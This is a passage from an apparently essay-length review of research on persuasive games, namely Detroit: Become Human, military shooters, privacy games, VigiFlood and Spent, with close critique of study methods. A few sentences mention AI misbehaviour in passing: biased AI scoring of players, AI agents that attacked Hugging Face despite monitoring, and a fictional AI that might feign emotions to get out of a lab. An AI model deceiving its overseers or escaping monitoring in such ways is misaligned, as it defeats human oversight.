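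*Rehearsing the Future* describes a free online version of this kind of exercise, made for one player and scored by an AI. Its makers wanted to open up a format they call expensive and exclusive to elite groups. They ask whether their version can reproduce what happens between people, and whether leaving the scoring to an AI is responsible. Those worries are fair, since the model that scored players in *AI Judgment Day* seemed to give higher scores to engineers and to answers in Italian, and there was no facilitator to overrule it.

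## What players take from commercial games about AI

*Intelligence Rising* reached a few hundred people in four years. *Detroit: Become Human*, which the French studio Quantic Dream released for the PlayStation 4 in May 2018, had 1.5 million players within ten weeks. Lagrange (2023) reports in *Individualized Communal Experience* that these players spent 20 million hours in the game, about 13 hours each, and that the studio had sold more than 8 million copies by January 2023. Nobody had to interest these people in AI risk first, because they wanted to play a thriller about androids.

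In *Detroit: Become Human*, the player controls androids, who are the victims in the story. *How decisive are you while playing a video game?* (Bubnowska, 2025) quotes an interview in which director David Cage said that he and his colleagues wanted to talk about "segregation, discrimination, domestic violence". He therefore intended players to sympathise with the machines. Only someone who hopes the game will make the public wary of AI would see that sympathy as an unintended message. The studio did suggest that such a world could be coming. The game's Steam page describes its world as "perhaps our future", and Chloe, the android who hosts the main menu, tells new players much the same.

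### Why players side with the androids

The story takes place in Detroit in 2038, when the company CyberLife sells affordable androids for housework, childcare, police work and sex. Some androids begin to feel emotions and stop obeying, and people call them deviants. The player switches between three androids. Connor hunts deviants for the police with Hank, a detective who hates androids. Kara, a housekeeper, runs away with a little girl, Alice, to save her from her violent father, Todd. Markus, a carer, comes to lead the androids' fight for freedom.

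Each chapter branches according to what the player says and does, and the player sometimes has only seconds to decide. Any of the three can die. The story continues without Kara or Markus if they die, but CyberLife replaces Connor with a new model. After each chapter, a flowchart shows the player's path, hides the contents of the branches they missed, and lets them compare their choices with those of other players.

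Much of the sympathy for the androids comes from how the game portrays them and the humans around them. Bubnowska points out that the cruel characters are mostly human. Todd torments both Kara and his own child, and Zlatko kidnaps and tortures androids. Even Hank is a distrustful alcoholic, while Connor is honest and open. When androids hurt people, they are usually defending themselves. Markus rides in a separate android compartment on the bus, a clear reference to racial segregation. The player spends hours protecting Alice as a human child before learning that she is an android too, and a player who decides that this makes no difference has accepted the game's main argument.

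*Detroit* is awkward for anyone trying to warn people about AI. Safety researchers consider an AI that stops doing what its makers intended to be a failure, but the game presents such a machine as having become conscious. Connor's job is to find these machines, much as OpenAI's monitoring is supposed to catch agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. A player who applied the game's outlook to real AI might see the engineers who monitor a system or shut it down as its oppressors.

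The game also removes the uncertainty about whether an AI has feelings, because its writers decided that deviants do, and the player experiences the story from the deviants' side. With a real AI, people have to judge from what it says and does, and from what researchers can learn about its internal workings. Alex, the AI in Cotra's story, would have a good reason to sound like Kara if that could get it out of the lab.

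Sympathy for machines can still be reasonable. Whether an AI could suffer is a serious question, but it is separate from whether the AI is dangerous. A system could deserve kindness and still be unsafe to release. *Detroit* explores suffering in much more depth than danger. Most of its androids become self-aware only after someone "converts" them, so Bubnowska asks whether it is right to support a revolution by machines that are not yet aware but could be.

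### How much the player really decides

Bubnowska argues that the choices in *Detroit* are largely an illusion. Players can act only where the designers let them, and the story rewards them for siding with the androids. In one of the first scenes, Connor can save a fish or let it die, and saving it adds a short scene. Markus can lead a peaceful revolution or a violent one, but by then the story has made a strong case that the androids need a revolution. In Kara's happy ending, she becomes part of a conventional family, and the player receives a trophy for it.

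In Bubnowska's view, the designers also decide which victims players notice. The game draws much more attention to prejudice against androids than to the mistreatment of women. Kara spends her story fleeing and caring for a child, and is the only one of the three whose actions don't affect the others' stories. At the Eden Club, which rents out androids for sex, two female androids suffer abuse and fight back because they love each other. Bubnowska thinks players barely register the sexism because nothing in the rules marks it as wrong. She bases this on her own reading of the game and did not ask players what they had noticed.

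Some evidence suggests that the game doesn't push everyone toward the virtuous path. Bubnowska herself cites Agata Waszkiewicz, another scholar of the game, who observed that PlayStation trophies reward both the most peaceful and the most violent outcomes. A player who wants every trophy therefore has to be cruel at some point.

In Lagrange's survey of 268 players, most chose the same branches the first time they played. 97 percent kept Kara close to Alice, 84 percent kept Markus peaceful, and 88 percent had Connor refuse to shoot an android called Chloe in a test of his empathy. These figures combine players who replayed the game with those who didn't, and leave out anyone who couldn't remember.

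This could mean that the game steers players, or that most people are kind to a frightened child and reluctant to shoot someone who looks human. A version with a gentler Todd and a less appealing Kara would help separate the two explanations. On a scale from 0 to 7, players rated their control over the story at 5.4 on average, but the predictability of their choices' outcomes at only 3.6.

Many players then replayed the game and made different choices. Among replayers who remembered their earlier choices, 71 percent changed how Kara treated Alice, 44 percent changed whether Connor fired, and 26 percent changed Markus's approach. The most common reason for replaying, given by 191 of the 221 replayers, was to see the parts of the flowchart they had missed. A player who is cold to Alice the second time probably wants to see the scene and has not changed their mind about androids. Choices in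 a branching game are therefore a poor measure of what people believe, especially after the first time through.

### The morals players bring with them

When they first play, people seem to rely on the morals they already have. *I Don't Want To Shoot The Android* (Arrambide et al., 2022) combined interviews with 19 players and a questionnaire about their moral views. According to Lagrange's summary, the players' moral intuitions and how much they cared about a character both influenced their decisions in the game. Lagrange objects that the study overlooks how often these motives conflict in *Detroit*. For example, Kara can take a bus ticket and lie about it, which helps her and Alice but is wrong. A player who takes the ticket may have weak principles or may be very fond of Kara.

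Craig, Edwards and Edwards (2020), in *But They're My Avatar*, interviewed 18 players and found two main themes in how they explained their decisions: the emotions the android showed or lacked, and the player's strategy. Holl and Melzer (2021) analysed the choice statistics in the flowcharts. According to Lagrange, they found that players were more likely to make moral choices under time pressure and when the characters involved were not human.

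Interviews with 18 or 19 people can show how players reason, but not how common each kind of reasoning is. These studies also did not set out to measure whether players thought differently about AI afterwards. If players apply their existing morals to androids, the game may have taught them nothing new about right and wrong, but it may have persuaded them that those morals cover machines. Finding that out would require asking players before and after they played.

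In Lagrange's larger survey, players rated their immersion in the story 6.5 out of 7 on average, and most said they had chosen what they would do themselves. They also rated how far they felt they were in each android's shoes, giving Connor 5.6, Markus 4.9 and Kara 4.8. Lagrange suggests that Connor may score highest because the player can decide whether he develops empathy, or because he is the only white male protagonist. If the second explanation is right, players' sympathy for a machine depends partly on whom it resembles, which is unrelated to whether it can feel.

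These players were unusually keen. Lagrange recruited them through Reddit and Facebook groups about the game and through her own Twitter account, and their average age was 23. She acknowledges the bias toward fans, and replay rates give a rough idea of its size. In her survey, 83 percent of players had replayed the game, five times on average, whereas Cage says that 50 to 60 percent of his players replay at least one branch.

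The survey also included an open question about whether the game had made players more sensitive to certain issues. The answers could have shown whether players were thinking about AI, racism or something else, but Lagrange's paper doesn't report them. On average, players felt the game had little effect on how they saw choices in their own lives. They gave a mean rating of 2.6 out of 7 for picturing their own map of choices when making an important decision, though answers varied widely.

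### Would you consider a relationship with an android?

Quantic Dream polled players itself, inside *Detroit*. Chloe asks them about God, technology and androids, and they can see the results as percentages. In May 2018, just after the release, COGconnected reported that 67 percent had answered yes to the question "Would you consider having a relationship with an android that looks like a human?"

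The article describes the respondents only as "users" and doesn't give their number. They had the game within days of its release and agreed to take part. CGMagazine's *In-game Survey Gives Glimpse at Acceptance to Robot Filled Future* reported that 63 percent had said yes by the eve of the release, when only journalists, YouTubers and other influencers had copies. If the poll is cumulative, the 67 percent includes their answers. By 21 June, according to GamingPH's *Detroit Become Human Survey Results* (2018), 65 percent had said yes and 17 percent no, with 18 percent unsure.

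The poll can't show that the game made anyone fonder of androids, because there is no control group and people who buy a game about androids may have liked the idea already. It is also unclear how much of the game respondents had played. COGconnected reports that the poll appears when the player logs in, GamingPH that it comes after several missions, and CGMagazine that it comes at the end. COGconnected also notes that the question didn't specify what kind of relationship it meant.

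Chloe, the interviewer, is a friendly, lifelike android asking people how they feel about lifelike androids, so some may answer more warmly than they would on a paper questionnaire. In Quantic Dream's *How Chloe Became Human*, one of her designers mentions "a slightly seductive side" and compares her to a receptionist who reassures visitors.

In GamingPH's figures, 72 percent also thought technology could become a threat to mankind, 71 percent thought machines could one day develop consciousness, and 50 percent would let an android look after their children. If the same people answered every question, at least 37 percent both saw a possible threat and would consider a relationship, because the 72 percent who saw a threat and the 65 percent who would consider a relationship add up to 137. Sympathy for machines evidently doesn't rule out fear of technology. But the question about a threat covers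 all technology, so somebody thinking of nuclear weapons could say yes without worrying about AI.

CGMagazine's early group was more worried, with 79 percent seeing a threat. The later figure includes many people who had not answered before, so the difference does not show that playing the game reassured anyone. The early group also seems to have been much less moved than Lagrange's fans, as only 17 percent said that a moment in the game had resonated with them personally. A claim about what players feel can depend heavily on whether they are reviewers with a deadline or members of a fan forum.

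All these answers also date from 2018, when people knew fluent, sympathetic machines mainly from fiction. Many players now talk to chatbots every day, which could make a relationship with an android seem more plausible or less romantic. If Quantic Dream has kept the answers with their dates, it could publish them year by year. The game's buyers will have changed too, but a sharp shift in the answers after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would be worth investigating.

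### AI weapons that players can beat

Military shooters tend to treat AI as an enemy. In *Ghost Recon: Future Soldier*, robots like Boston Dynamics' four-legged BigDog stalk the Arctic, and in *Call of Duty: Advanced Warfare*, swarms of drones attack Seoul in 2054. Paolo Franco and Guangyu Qiao-Franco, who described their research for PRIO, found that the developers present such weapons as threats to humanity's existence to warn players about a future to avoid.

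Franco and Qiao-Franco spent six months studying 19 military games and their players. They watched hours of YouTube videos in which players commented on games as they played. They also read fan wikis, Reddit forums, developers' press releases and articles in the gaming press. This method, an online version of an anthropologist's fieldwork, records players' reactions as they happen and in their own words.

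Some players seemed to take the warning seriously, realising that AI could make future battlefields deadlier and that such a war might reach their own homes. But a drone that kills the player almost every time is no fun to fight, so developers make AI weapons weaker than the story suggests. Players learn to destroy them by the dozen, which, the researchers argue, weakens the message about how lethal they are.

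Bogost's idea that a game's rules can convey an argument helps explain the problem. Characters warn that humanity may not survive these machines, but the rules let one soldier with a rifle defeat them. A drone that kills the soldier sets the player back only a minute or so, because the soldier comes back to life and tries again. A player could conclude that AI weapons are frightening but manageable if soldiers are skilled enough. That comforting belief could weaken support for regulating the weapons.

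Franco and Qiao-Franco do not report how many players there were, so readers cannot tell how many reacted in each way. People who record themselves playing are also performing for an audience, and may joke about a robot that worried them or exaggerate a fright. The researchers did not compare players' views before and after a game. They provide good evidence that the story and the rules conflict, but weaker evidence of which one players believe after they stop playing.

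Making the drones deadlier would fix only part of the problem. An enemy drone that attacks the player's soldier has correctly identified a combatant, so fighting it teaches little about the danger of an AI that mistakes a farmer for a fighter. A developer could show that danger by casting the player as the farmer, with no weapon and no way to prove who they are. Horror games have long made players hide from things they can't kill, so such a game could still be exciting, though it would probably disappoint players who expected *Call of Duty*.

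## Tests of games that teach privacy

The studies of *Detroit: Become Human* and military shooters had no control group. Researchers have compared players with non-players for a few games about privacy, which are the tested games most similar to the surveillance stories. These privacy games are more modest than *Orwell*. One teaches people to lock a watch, and another teaches students to plan research without mishandling people's data.

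### Five minutes of play and a week's wait

In the online game *(Smart)Watch Out!*, the player walks a character through a small town to the shop and collects coins on the way. Villagers pay for correct answers to privacy questions. Thieves trigger timed challenges in which the player must use the menus of a simulated smartwatch to turn on the screen lock, switch off GPS or stop an app from reading text messages.

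In *(Smart)Watch Out! Encouraging Privacy-Protective Behavior through Interactive Games*, Williams, Nurse and Creese (2019) tested the game on 504 smartwatch owners recruited through a crowdsourcing site. Everyone filled in a questionnaire. A week later, a randomly chosen half watched a short video and played for five minutes, while the other 252 did nothing. After one more week, everyone answered the same questions again.

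The questionnaire measured concern and behaviour separately. For concern, it asked how people would feel if a thief saw the data on their watch, if companies spied on its location, or if the watch shared their text messages with another company. For behaviour, it asked how often they used a screen lock, used GPS and refused permissions to apps. Decoy questions about dirty screens and flat batteries helped hide its focus on privacy.

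The players' overall concern score didn't change, but it had little room to rise because more than 90 percent of participants already disliked the idea of companies tracking them or sharing their messages. Their behaviour did change. Before the game, 57 percent of all participants often used a screen lock and 24 percent often checked app permissions. A week after playing, 64 percent of players often used a screen lock and 32 percent often checked permissions. Their use of GPS stayed about the same, perhaps because they wanted the maps. The effect size (d), which compares a change with the spread of people's scores, was 0.28 for behaviour overall. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. The control group's behaviour didn't change significantly.

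The game still seems to have affected people's sense of danger. In the final questionnaire, 49 percent of the players said they felt under threat, compared with 32 percent of the control group. The concern questions covered only how bad an event would be, not how likely it was. Makers of games about AI could easily run into the same problem. Almost everybody would be displeased by an AI takeover, so a game could persuade many players that one might happen without raising their displeasure.

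The behaviour results are self-reported, and the players had just been through a session about watch privacy, so they could guess what the researchers hoped to hear. The control group had no such hint. Because that group did nothing, the study can't rule out that the video alone would have worked as well as the game. The main statistical tests compared each group with its own earlier answers, so they didn't directly test whether the players had changed more than the control group.

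A much smaller follow-up dealt with several of these problems. In *Smartwatch Games*, Williams, Nurse and Creese (2019) lent watches to ten students and logged the settings every five minutes for 52 days. Five students, chosen at random, played a privacy game on the watch. The other five played the same game with challenges about ordinary tasks such as adjusting the brightness. The researchers asked the students to play for ten minutes three times a day on nine days, then deleted the games and kept logging for 18 days.

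The privacy players used screen locks significantly more afterwards (p = 0.043, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about four times in a hundred). Four of the five control players still never restricted their settings. The study measured real behaviour, and its control group also played a real game, but the result comes from five players who were using borrowed watches and had never owned one. They also had far more practice than the people who played for five minutes.

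### Is the privacy paradox a paradox?

The privacy paradox is the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how little they do to protect it. Williams and colleagues counted people as showing it if their concern score was at least two points higher than their behaviour score, both out of five. The share of players who showed it fell from 45.6 to 29.4 percent, or from 115 people to 74. In the control group, the share fell from 40.9 to 39.7 percent, a drop of three people.

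This looks more dramatic than a small effect on behaviour, partly because of the two-point cut-off. For example, a woman who would be very displeased by all three events has a concern score of 5. She always locks her watch (5 points), often uses GPS (2, because using it exposes her location) and rarely refuses permissions (2). Her behaviour score is the average, 3, which is two points below her concern score, so she shows the paradox. If she changes one habit by one step, refusing permissions occasionally instead of rarely, her behaviour score rises to 3.33 and she no longer shows it.

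She may also have been consistent from the start. Someone who hates the thought of a company following her can still decide that she needs directions. The two scales measure different things, and there is no natural way to convert points of displeasure into points of GPS use.

Other research suggests that concern and action are more closely connected than the name "privacy paradox" implies. The Benton Institute's *Why We're So Hypocritical About Online Privacy* summarises a meta-analysis that pooled 166 studies covering 75,269 people in 34 countries. People who were more concerned and better informed tended to use fewer online services, choose stronger security settings and disclose less, except on social media, where even worried people shared freely. But Wang, Dienlin and Metzger surveyed 1,398 American social media users and found no evidence of the paradox there.

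These findings don't necessarily contradict the smartwatch study, because worried people can take more precautions than unworried people and still take very few. That counts as a paradox if the researcher compares people's precautions with what their worries would seem to warrant, but not if the researcher compares people with one another.

In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) argues instead that people's choices are consistent but made with incomplete information about the risks. This would explain why the smartwatch players did more to protect themselves without becoming more displeased by spying. On this account, they already cared, and the game showed them a danger and which menu to open. Cofone attributes the uncertainty to the structure of the market and wants regulation that makes data collection more transparent. A game can't remove all of that uncertainty, because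 players who learn where the permissions menu is still don't know what a company will do with their messages two years from now.

### Confidence and what players really know

In the final questionnaire, 75 percent of the smartwatch players said they understood how to protect their watch and 64 percent felt confident that they could. Both figures were significantly higher than in the control group, but nobody tested whether the players were right.

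*Correcting overconfidence in online privacy* (2023) reports two studies. The first found that internet users misjudge how much they know, which can make them overconfident. The second was a survey experiment that replaced people's own estimates of their knowledge with OPLIS, a test of knowledge about online privacy. Playing an educational game raised confidence overall and also corrected overconfidence.

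A game can raise players' average confidence about privacy while making some of them less confident. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that Ana scores 8 for knowledge of privacy but rates her confidence at 4, while Ben scores 3 and rates his at 7. After the game, Ana's confidence is 8 and Ben's is 5. A researcher who looked only at the average, which rose from 5.5 to 6.5, would miss that Ben's confidence fell and is now closer to his actual knowledge.

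However, the correction didn't lead people to look for more information. This is disappointing, because discovering that you know less than you thought is an obvious reason to find out more.

Williams and colleagues based their game on Protection Motivation Theory, which holds that people protect themselves when they feel threatened and also believe they can do something effective without too much trouble or expense. The theory suggests that a game meant to make people warier should also make them confident, because people who are afraid but not confident may give up. Among the people who did not feel able to protect their watch, 24 percent thought attackers were too skilled.

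The theory works well for a watch, because the owner can lock it, but less well for a surveillance dystopia. Citizens of The Nation in *Orwell* can't switch off the government's access to their messages, and a game that made players feel personally safe from such a system would mislead them. If players are to feel capable of anything, it should probably be something people do together, such as campaigning for a law, which none of these tests covered.

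### Panopticon and the people who handle the data

*Panopticon* is a board game for data science students, who may later decide what data companies collect about people. It works like *Monopoly* with apps in place of streets. Players start with 1,000 data points, which serve as money. To claim an app, a player pays and then has two minutes to design a privacy-respecting experiment for it. Rivals who land on the app pay to use it and can criticise the design. A teacher scores each criticism from 0 to 15. The app loses that many of its 15 trust points, and the critic earns ten times as many data points. The owner loses the app when its trust reaches zero.

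In *Panopticon*, Tian, Chu and colleagues (2025) compared 36 students who played in groups of three for 40 minutes with 36 who studied the game's design worksheet alone for at least ten minutes. Each student planned one experiment for an app beforehand and another afterward. One task was to test whether watching videos together stops long-distance couples from breaking up, and the other was to test whether seeing spending sorted into categories helps people save. Half the students got the tasks in the opposite order. Two privacy researchers rated all 144 plans against ten yes-or-no criteria without knowing which group each plan came from.

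The score was the share of applicable criteria that a design met. It rose by 0.236 among players and 0.052 among worksheet readers, or roughly two more criteria out of ten for players and half a criterion for readers. The paper reports this as a 354 percent increase in learning outcomes. The players' gain was 354 percent larger than the readers' gain, but that percentage makes the effect sound bigger than it was because the readers gained so little. If the readers had gained only 0.01, the same gain among players would have been reported as a 2,260 percent increase.

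Players improved most at explaining how they would process the data (up 0.458) and use it (up 0.333). They also got better at making sure users understood what would happen to their data (up 0.278). They barely improved (up 0.014) on the criterion that covered whether a design was lawful, whether its benefits outweighed the risks and whether it collected only what it needed. One design that the paper presents as an improvement begins by asking for consent and then collects scores for how intimate each couple is. The task called for research on couples, but someone can get better at planning a study without becoming more reluctant to collect private information.

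The study design also favoured the game. Players spent up to four times as long on the subject, and a member of the research team gave them feedback. A quarter of the players were graduates, against 8 percent of the worksheet readers, although the statistical analysis allowed for education. Tian and colleagues don't say whether they assigned students to the two groups at random. A fairer test would have given the worksheet readers 40 minutes and a teacher. Still, 26 of the 36 players asked to carry on after time was up, and worksheet readers seem unlikely to have done the same.

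In *Panopticon*, a company with bad privacy practices loses its market because users notice. The smartwatch study gives reason to doubt this lesson, since real users often keep the app. Tian and colleagues acknowledge the game's "privacy-first idealism" and defend it as a simplification for beginners. The simplification may be useful for practice, but a student who believes it could be surprised by how their first employer treats privacy.

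### Deciding when to sound the alarm

*VigiFlood* isn't about privacy, but it tests a method that many AI games rely on, making the player the decision-maker. Adam (2020) designed it after flash floods killed 15 people in the Aude, in south-west France, in October 2018. Forecasters had issued an orange warning, but many residents ignored it because they had seen so many. The forecasters raised it to red only after several towns were under water.

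The player receives an uncertain rain forecast and chooses a warning level from green to red. Simulated residents then decide whether to leave. A false alarm lowers their trust, and a flood without a warning lowers it more. Adam hoped that people who had struggled with this choice would forgive forecasters for false alarms and stay alert the next time.

The test used an online questionnaire that imitated the game. It gave people a series of forecasts, such as an amount of rain with a percentage certainty, and asked which colour they would announce. Adam collected 80 responses, mostly through her family and professional contacts. People answered the same questions about floods before and after the exercise, in one sitting, and there was no control group.

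Afterwards, people thought it was harder to set the right level and took orange warnings more seriously. Their sense of their own responsibility hardly changed. The share who said they would stay vigilant after two false alarms rose from 58.82 to 67.65 percent. Those percentages give whole numbers of people only if 34 or 68 answered the question, so the increase was three or six people. The share who said they would look for information during an orange warning rose from 78 to 82 percent, but slightly fewer said they would prepare their house or move their car. Adam points out that people may have given the answer they thought she wanted, and that they may not do what they intended under the stress of a real flood.

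Even so, people who took the forecaster's place became more aware of the forecaster's difficulties. That was the goal for flood warnings, because residents are safer if they keep trusting forecasters. The makers of a game about an AI company might be much less pleased if players became more aware of the company's difficulties.

### Which effects appeared, and how long they lasted

The evidence is strongest for changes in behaviour, which is surprising because behaviour is usually the hardest thing to change. But the changes were small, and players had practised those exact actions in the game. For example, they practised turning on a screen lock and later reported using one more often. A player who finishes *Orwell* worried about the state has not practised any comparable action. The effect was still present after a week in the large study, and over the 18 days after play among the five students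 who played the privacy game. Williams and colleagues accept that people might return to their old habits after a month.

The evidence that *Panopticon* players became more skilled is also convincing, but the researchers measured skill in the same session, minutes after players got the advice. The smartwatch players felt more threatened a week after playing, though the prospect of spying bothered them no more than before.

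Opinion is the least tested of the four. *VigiFlood* changed how hard people thought a forecaster's job was, at least for a few minutes. Nobody asked the smartwatch players whether they wanted stricter rules for the companies that collect their data. They might have wanted them after seeing how much a watch reveals, or thought them unnecessary because they now knew where the settings were.

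## Tests of a poverty game and a misinformation game

*Spent* is a free browser game meant to change what people think about the poor. An advertising agency designed it in 2011 for Urban Ministries of Durham, a charity in North Carolina. The player is an unemployed single parent with $1,000 in the bank who has to get through 30 days without running out of money. After choosing a job and somewhere to live, the player faces one bill or emergency after another. If the car breaks down, for example, paying for the repair may leave too little for rent. A player who takes the bus instead may arrive late at work too often and lose the job.

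The charity wants players to see that circumstances beyond people's control can keep them poor. One psychologist who tried the game ran out of money on day 15 and donated to the charity in a colleague's honour, according to *Why are the Poor Poor and Why Does it Matter?* Experiments with other players have had conflicting results.

### Playing the game or watching someone else play

Roussos and Dovidio (2016), in *Playing below the poverty line*, expected *Spent* to have two opposing effects on players. Living as a poor person might make them more sympathetic to the poor. But the control that games give players might make them less sympathetic, because people tend to judge the poor more harshly if they think the poor control their own situation. To separate these effects, they randomly assigned 227 American adults to play *Spent*, to watch a recording of someone else playing it, or to play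 a game about preparing a town for a natural disaster. The watchers saw the same kinds of misfortune as the players but made no decisions.

The average scores afterwards were:

| Measure | Played *Spent* | Watched *Spent* | Played the disaster game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 2.98 | 3.46 | 2.49 |
| Belief that the poor control their situation (1 to 6) | 3.03 | 2.85 | 3.18 |
| Warmth toward the poor (1 to 50) | 34.2 | 36.3 | 32.5 |
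| Support for anti-poverty policies (1 to 6) | 4.39 | 4.72 | 4.23 |

The watchers were significantly more sympathetic than the disaster players on all four measures. The *Spent* players felt more empathy than the disaster players, but the differences on the other three measures were small enough to be due to chance. Roussos and Dovidio concluded that playing *Spent* had no positive effect on attitudes toward the poor.

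The game may still have some effect. The players came out between the other two groups on every measure, so a larger study might have found a small benefit. The experiment also doesn't firmly show that watching works better than playing. Roussos and Dovidio directly compare the two for only one of the four measures, empathy, where the watchers' lead narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). They also excluded everyone who had watched one of the four recordings. That recording was much shorter than the others, which is a good reason to leave it out, but they also mention that it had produced less empathy and liking, and excluding it partly for that reason makes watching look more effective.

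Still, a recording is much cheaper to distribute than a game, and viewers can't get stuck. The Charleston students who had to watch a video of *Orwell* instead of playing it may have missed less than they thought.

### Does control make players blame the poor?

The *Spent* players felt more in control than the watchers did, even though fewer than half of them reached the end of the month and none could pay the next month's rent. Roussos and Dovidio reasoned that players might conclude that real poor people also have this control and could cope by choosing well. But in the first experiment, the *Spent* players did not blame the poor more than the disaster players did.

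In a second experiment, Roussos and Dovidio looked for the effect in people who didn't already blame the poor. They measured how strongly 47 students at an Ivy League university believed in meritocracy, the idea that people get ahead through ability and effort. At least a week later, the students played either *Spent* or *Garbage Dreams*, a game about the people who recycle Cairo's rubbish.

The two groups had similar attitudes on average, but among students who were sceptical of meritocracy, those who had played *Spent* felt about 1.5 points colder toward the poor on an 11-point scale and were more inclined to blame poor people for their poverty. The choice of game made no significant difference to students who believed in meritocracy. If the result is right, *Spent* mainly weakened the views of people who already agreed with its makers.

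The evidence for this reversal is thin. It comes from a few dozen students, and nobody measured their feelings about the poor before they played, so we can't tell whether *Spent* made the sceptics colder or *Garbage Dreams*, which also puts the player in the place of a disadvantaged group, made them warmer. One result from the first experiment also weighs slightly against the explanation. Players who got through the month should have felt that poverty was manageable, but they tended to be slightly more sympathetic than players who went broke. Roussos and Dovidio suggest that the players who got through saw more of the game and so learned more about poverty.

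Hernández-Ramos, Bachen and colleagues (2019), in *Experiencing Poverty in an Online Simulation*, call the idea about control "provocative but not supported by direct evidence". A direct test would change only the amount of control. One group could play *Spent* as it is, while another played a version in which the same disasters happened whatever the players chose. Roussos and Dovidio suggest making a similar game, in which players experience the hardships of poverty but cannot control them.

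### A dystopia the player can beat

The idea is still worth taking seriously for games about AI because many of them can be won. A player who brings down the minister in *Orwell* might conclude that people in real surveillance states could free themselves if they were brave enough. They might also blame Cassandra for what she carelessly wrote to her friends.

Roussos and Dovidio expect control to do the most harm when people already tend to blame the victims, so they would expect much less harm from a game about physical disability than from one about poverty. By the same reasoning, a game about people who share too much online is riskier than one about people whom a camera misidentifies, because few players would blame someone for resembling a suspect.

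The likely mistake is different in a game about an AI takeover. *The Choice Before Us* has no victims to blame, but a player who wins may decide that a sensible person in charge could handle the problem. Designers give players control partly to make them feel complicit in what happens, but it may also lead them to think the danger is manageable.

One way to avoid this is to make the game impossible to win. In *Rundown*, LC (2026) proposes a game about the environmental impact of AI. The player runs a data centre and has to keep the processors cool while limits on electricity get stricter every day and water use rises. Workers lose morale and people nearby protest. However well the player does, the data centre eventually fails. LC has not reported a test of this design. The game might convince players that demand for AI will outrun resources, or only that LC rigged the game. Players could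 also give up on the real problem.

*Universal Paperclips* handles this more cleverly. Players can win only by destroying everything, so they can't mistake a sense of control for safety.

### What players did after playing

Hernández-Ramos and colleagues measured what players did as well as what they thought. They randomly assigned 193 students at a Catholic university in the western United States to play *Spent* or an unrelated game, *Free Rice*. The *Spent* players supported anti-poverty policies more than the *Free Rice* players did and gave slightly more money to a charity for the poor, though the evidence for the extra donations was weak. But they were less likely to sign an online petition for a higher minimum wage.

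It seems odd that people who had become more supportive of such policies would be less willing to sign a petition. Part of the reason may be that *Spent* ends with an appeal for donations but no similar appeal for signatures. Some players may also have felt that they had done enough by giving money.

The *Spent* players also reported being happier with their own lives, perhaps because a month of imaginary poverty made their own circumstances look good. Alyssa was similarly grateful, after playing *Malapert*, to live somewhere that tries to respect privacy. Being happier did not make the *Spent* players more generous or more supportive of anti-poverty policies. Players who found the simulation realistic felt more empathy, which was associated with more support for helping the poor. This is a reason to set a game about AI in a plausible near future rather than a spectacular one.

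### Three weeks and five months later

The largest study of *Spent* involved 5,139 students aged 12 to 18, in 200 classes across four Midwestern states. In *The effect of a persuasive social impact game on affective learning* (2015), Dana Ruggiero compared classes that played *Spent* with classes that read a short first-person story about being homeless for a night and classes that only answered the questionnaires. Half the students answered the questionnaires before the lesson, and all of them answered straight afterwards and again three weeks later. Ruggiero matched similar classes instead of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

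The questionnaires measured attitudes toward homeless people and "affective learning", which covers how students feel about a subject and about learning it. According to Ruggiero's dissertation on the same study, *The effect of playing a persuasive game on attitude and affective learning*, playing raised affective learning by 1.57 points on a six-point scale and reading raised it by 0.66. Some of the players' gain may mean only that they enjoyed playing a game in class. The gain shrank over the next three weeks, although the players stayed ahead of the control group.

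At first, playing the game made no significant difference to attitudes toward homeless people, and reading the story seems to have made those attitudes worse. Three weeks later, the players' attitudes were significantly more positive than the control group's. Ruggiero calls this a sleeper effect, a term for persuasion that shows up only after a delay.

According to the article, attitude scores in all three groups fell after the first test, so the players did not gradually warm to homeless people, although the name suggests that they did. To use invented scores, if the players fell from 4.2 to 4.1 and the control group from 4.1 to 3.7, the players' lead would grow from 0.1 to 0.4 points even though they had become slightly colder. The game may therefore have limited a decline in attitudes instead of improving them. It is unclear why the control group's attitudes would decline in three weeks,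 though seeing the same questions again may have bored the students.

*Shifting attributions for poverty motivates opposition to inequality and enhances egalitarianism* (Piff, Wiwad and colleagues, 2020) reports a longer-lasting effect in an experiment with about 600 university students. *Spent* players were less supportive of inequality a day after playing, and this was still true after 155 days. They also acted in more egalitarian ways. The paper's explanation is nearly the opposite of Roussos and Dovidio's. Players learned to blame circumstances for poverty, and people who do so are less likely to think that the poor deserve it. In *Research uses simulation game to alter beliefs about poverty* (2020), Wiwad calls the evidence initial but the change lasting.

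These results conflict less than the explanations for them do. *Spent* may have a small positive effect on most people, which a study of 600 can detect and a study of 227 people in three groups can easily miss. In Roussos and Dovidio's table, the players fall between the watchers and the control group, which is consistent with a small effect. The game may also help some players and put others off, so that its overall effect depends on who takes part.

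Such effects last longer in some studies than in others. Hernández-Ramos and colleagues cite one study in which pharmacy students still felt more empathy for the poor nine months after playing *Spent*, and another in which an in-person poverty simulation changed participants' attitudes and increased their interest in civic action, but only temporarily. The maker of an AI game therefore can't assume that ten minutes of play is too short to have a lasting effect, or that a gain measured on the day of play will last.

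Participants in these studies also had to play, and Roussos and Dovidio asked questions during the game to check that players were paying attention. Someone who opens *Spent* at home can click through it as carelessly as the second player of *2072* did, or quit on day three.

### Hiding the message

Many games about social problems announce their purpose, and this can make them less persuasive. When people feel that someone is trying to change their minds, they often resist to protect their freedom to decide. Psychologists call this reactance, and it can happen even when people agree with the message. Kaufman and Flanagan (2015), in *A psychologically “embedded” approach to designing games for prosocial causes*, cite research in which forceful messages about flossing and drinking less alcohol worked worse than gentle ones, largely because the forceful messages made people angry.

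Kaufman and Flanagan try to avoid reactance by mixing a message with unrelated material or by disguising a game's purpose. Their party game *Awkward Moment* aims to reduce stereotypes about girls in science and mathematics. One player turns over a card describing an awkward situation, the others offer reactions from their hands, and the first player picks the best. Most situations are ordinary embarrassments, such as a humiliating photo going round the school. A few involve sexism, such as a shop selling girls' T-shirts that read "Math is hard."

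In a test with 309 children aged 12 to 14, some played a version in which five of the 12 situations involved bias, and others played a version with none. A control group answered the questions before playing. The children had to give six jobs to six characters, three of them female. Fifty-eight percent of those who had played the version with bias made a female character the scientist, compared with 18 percent of those who had played the neutral version and 25 percent of the control group. Random choice would have given 50 percent, so the version with bias seems to have brought the children close to having no preference.

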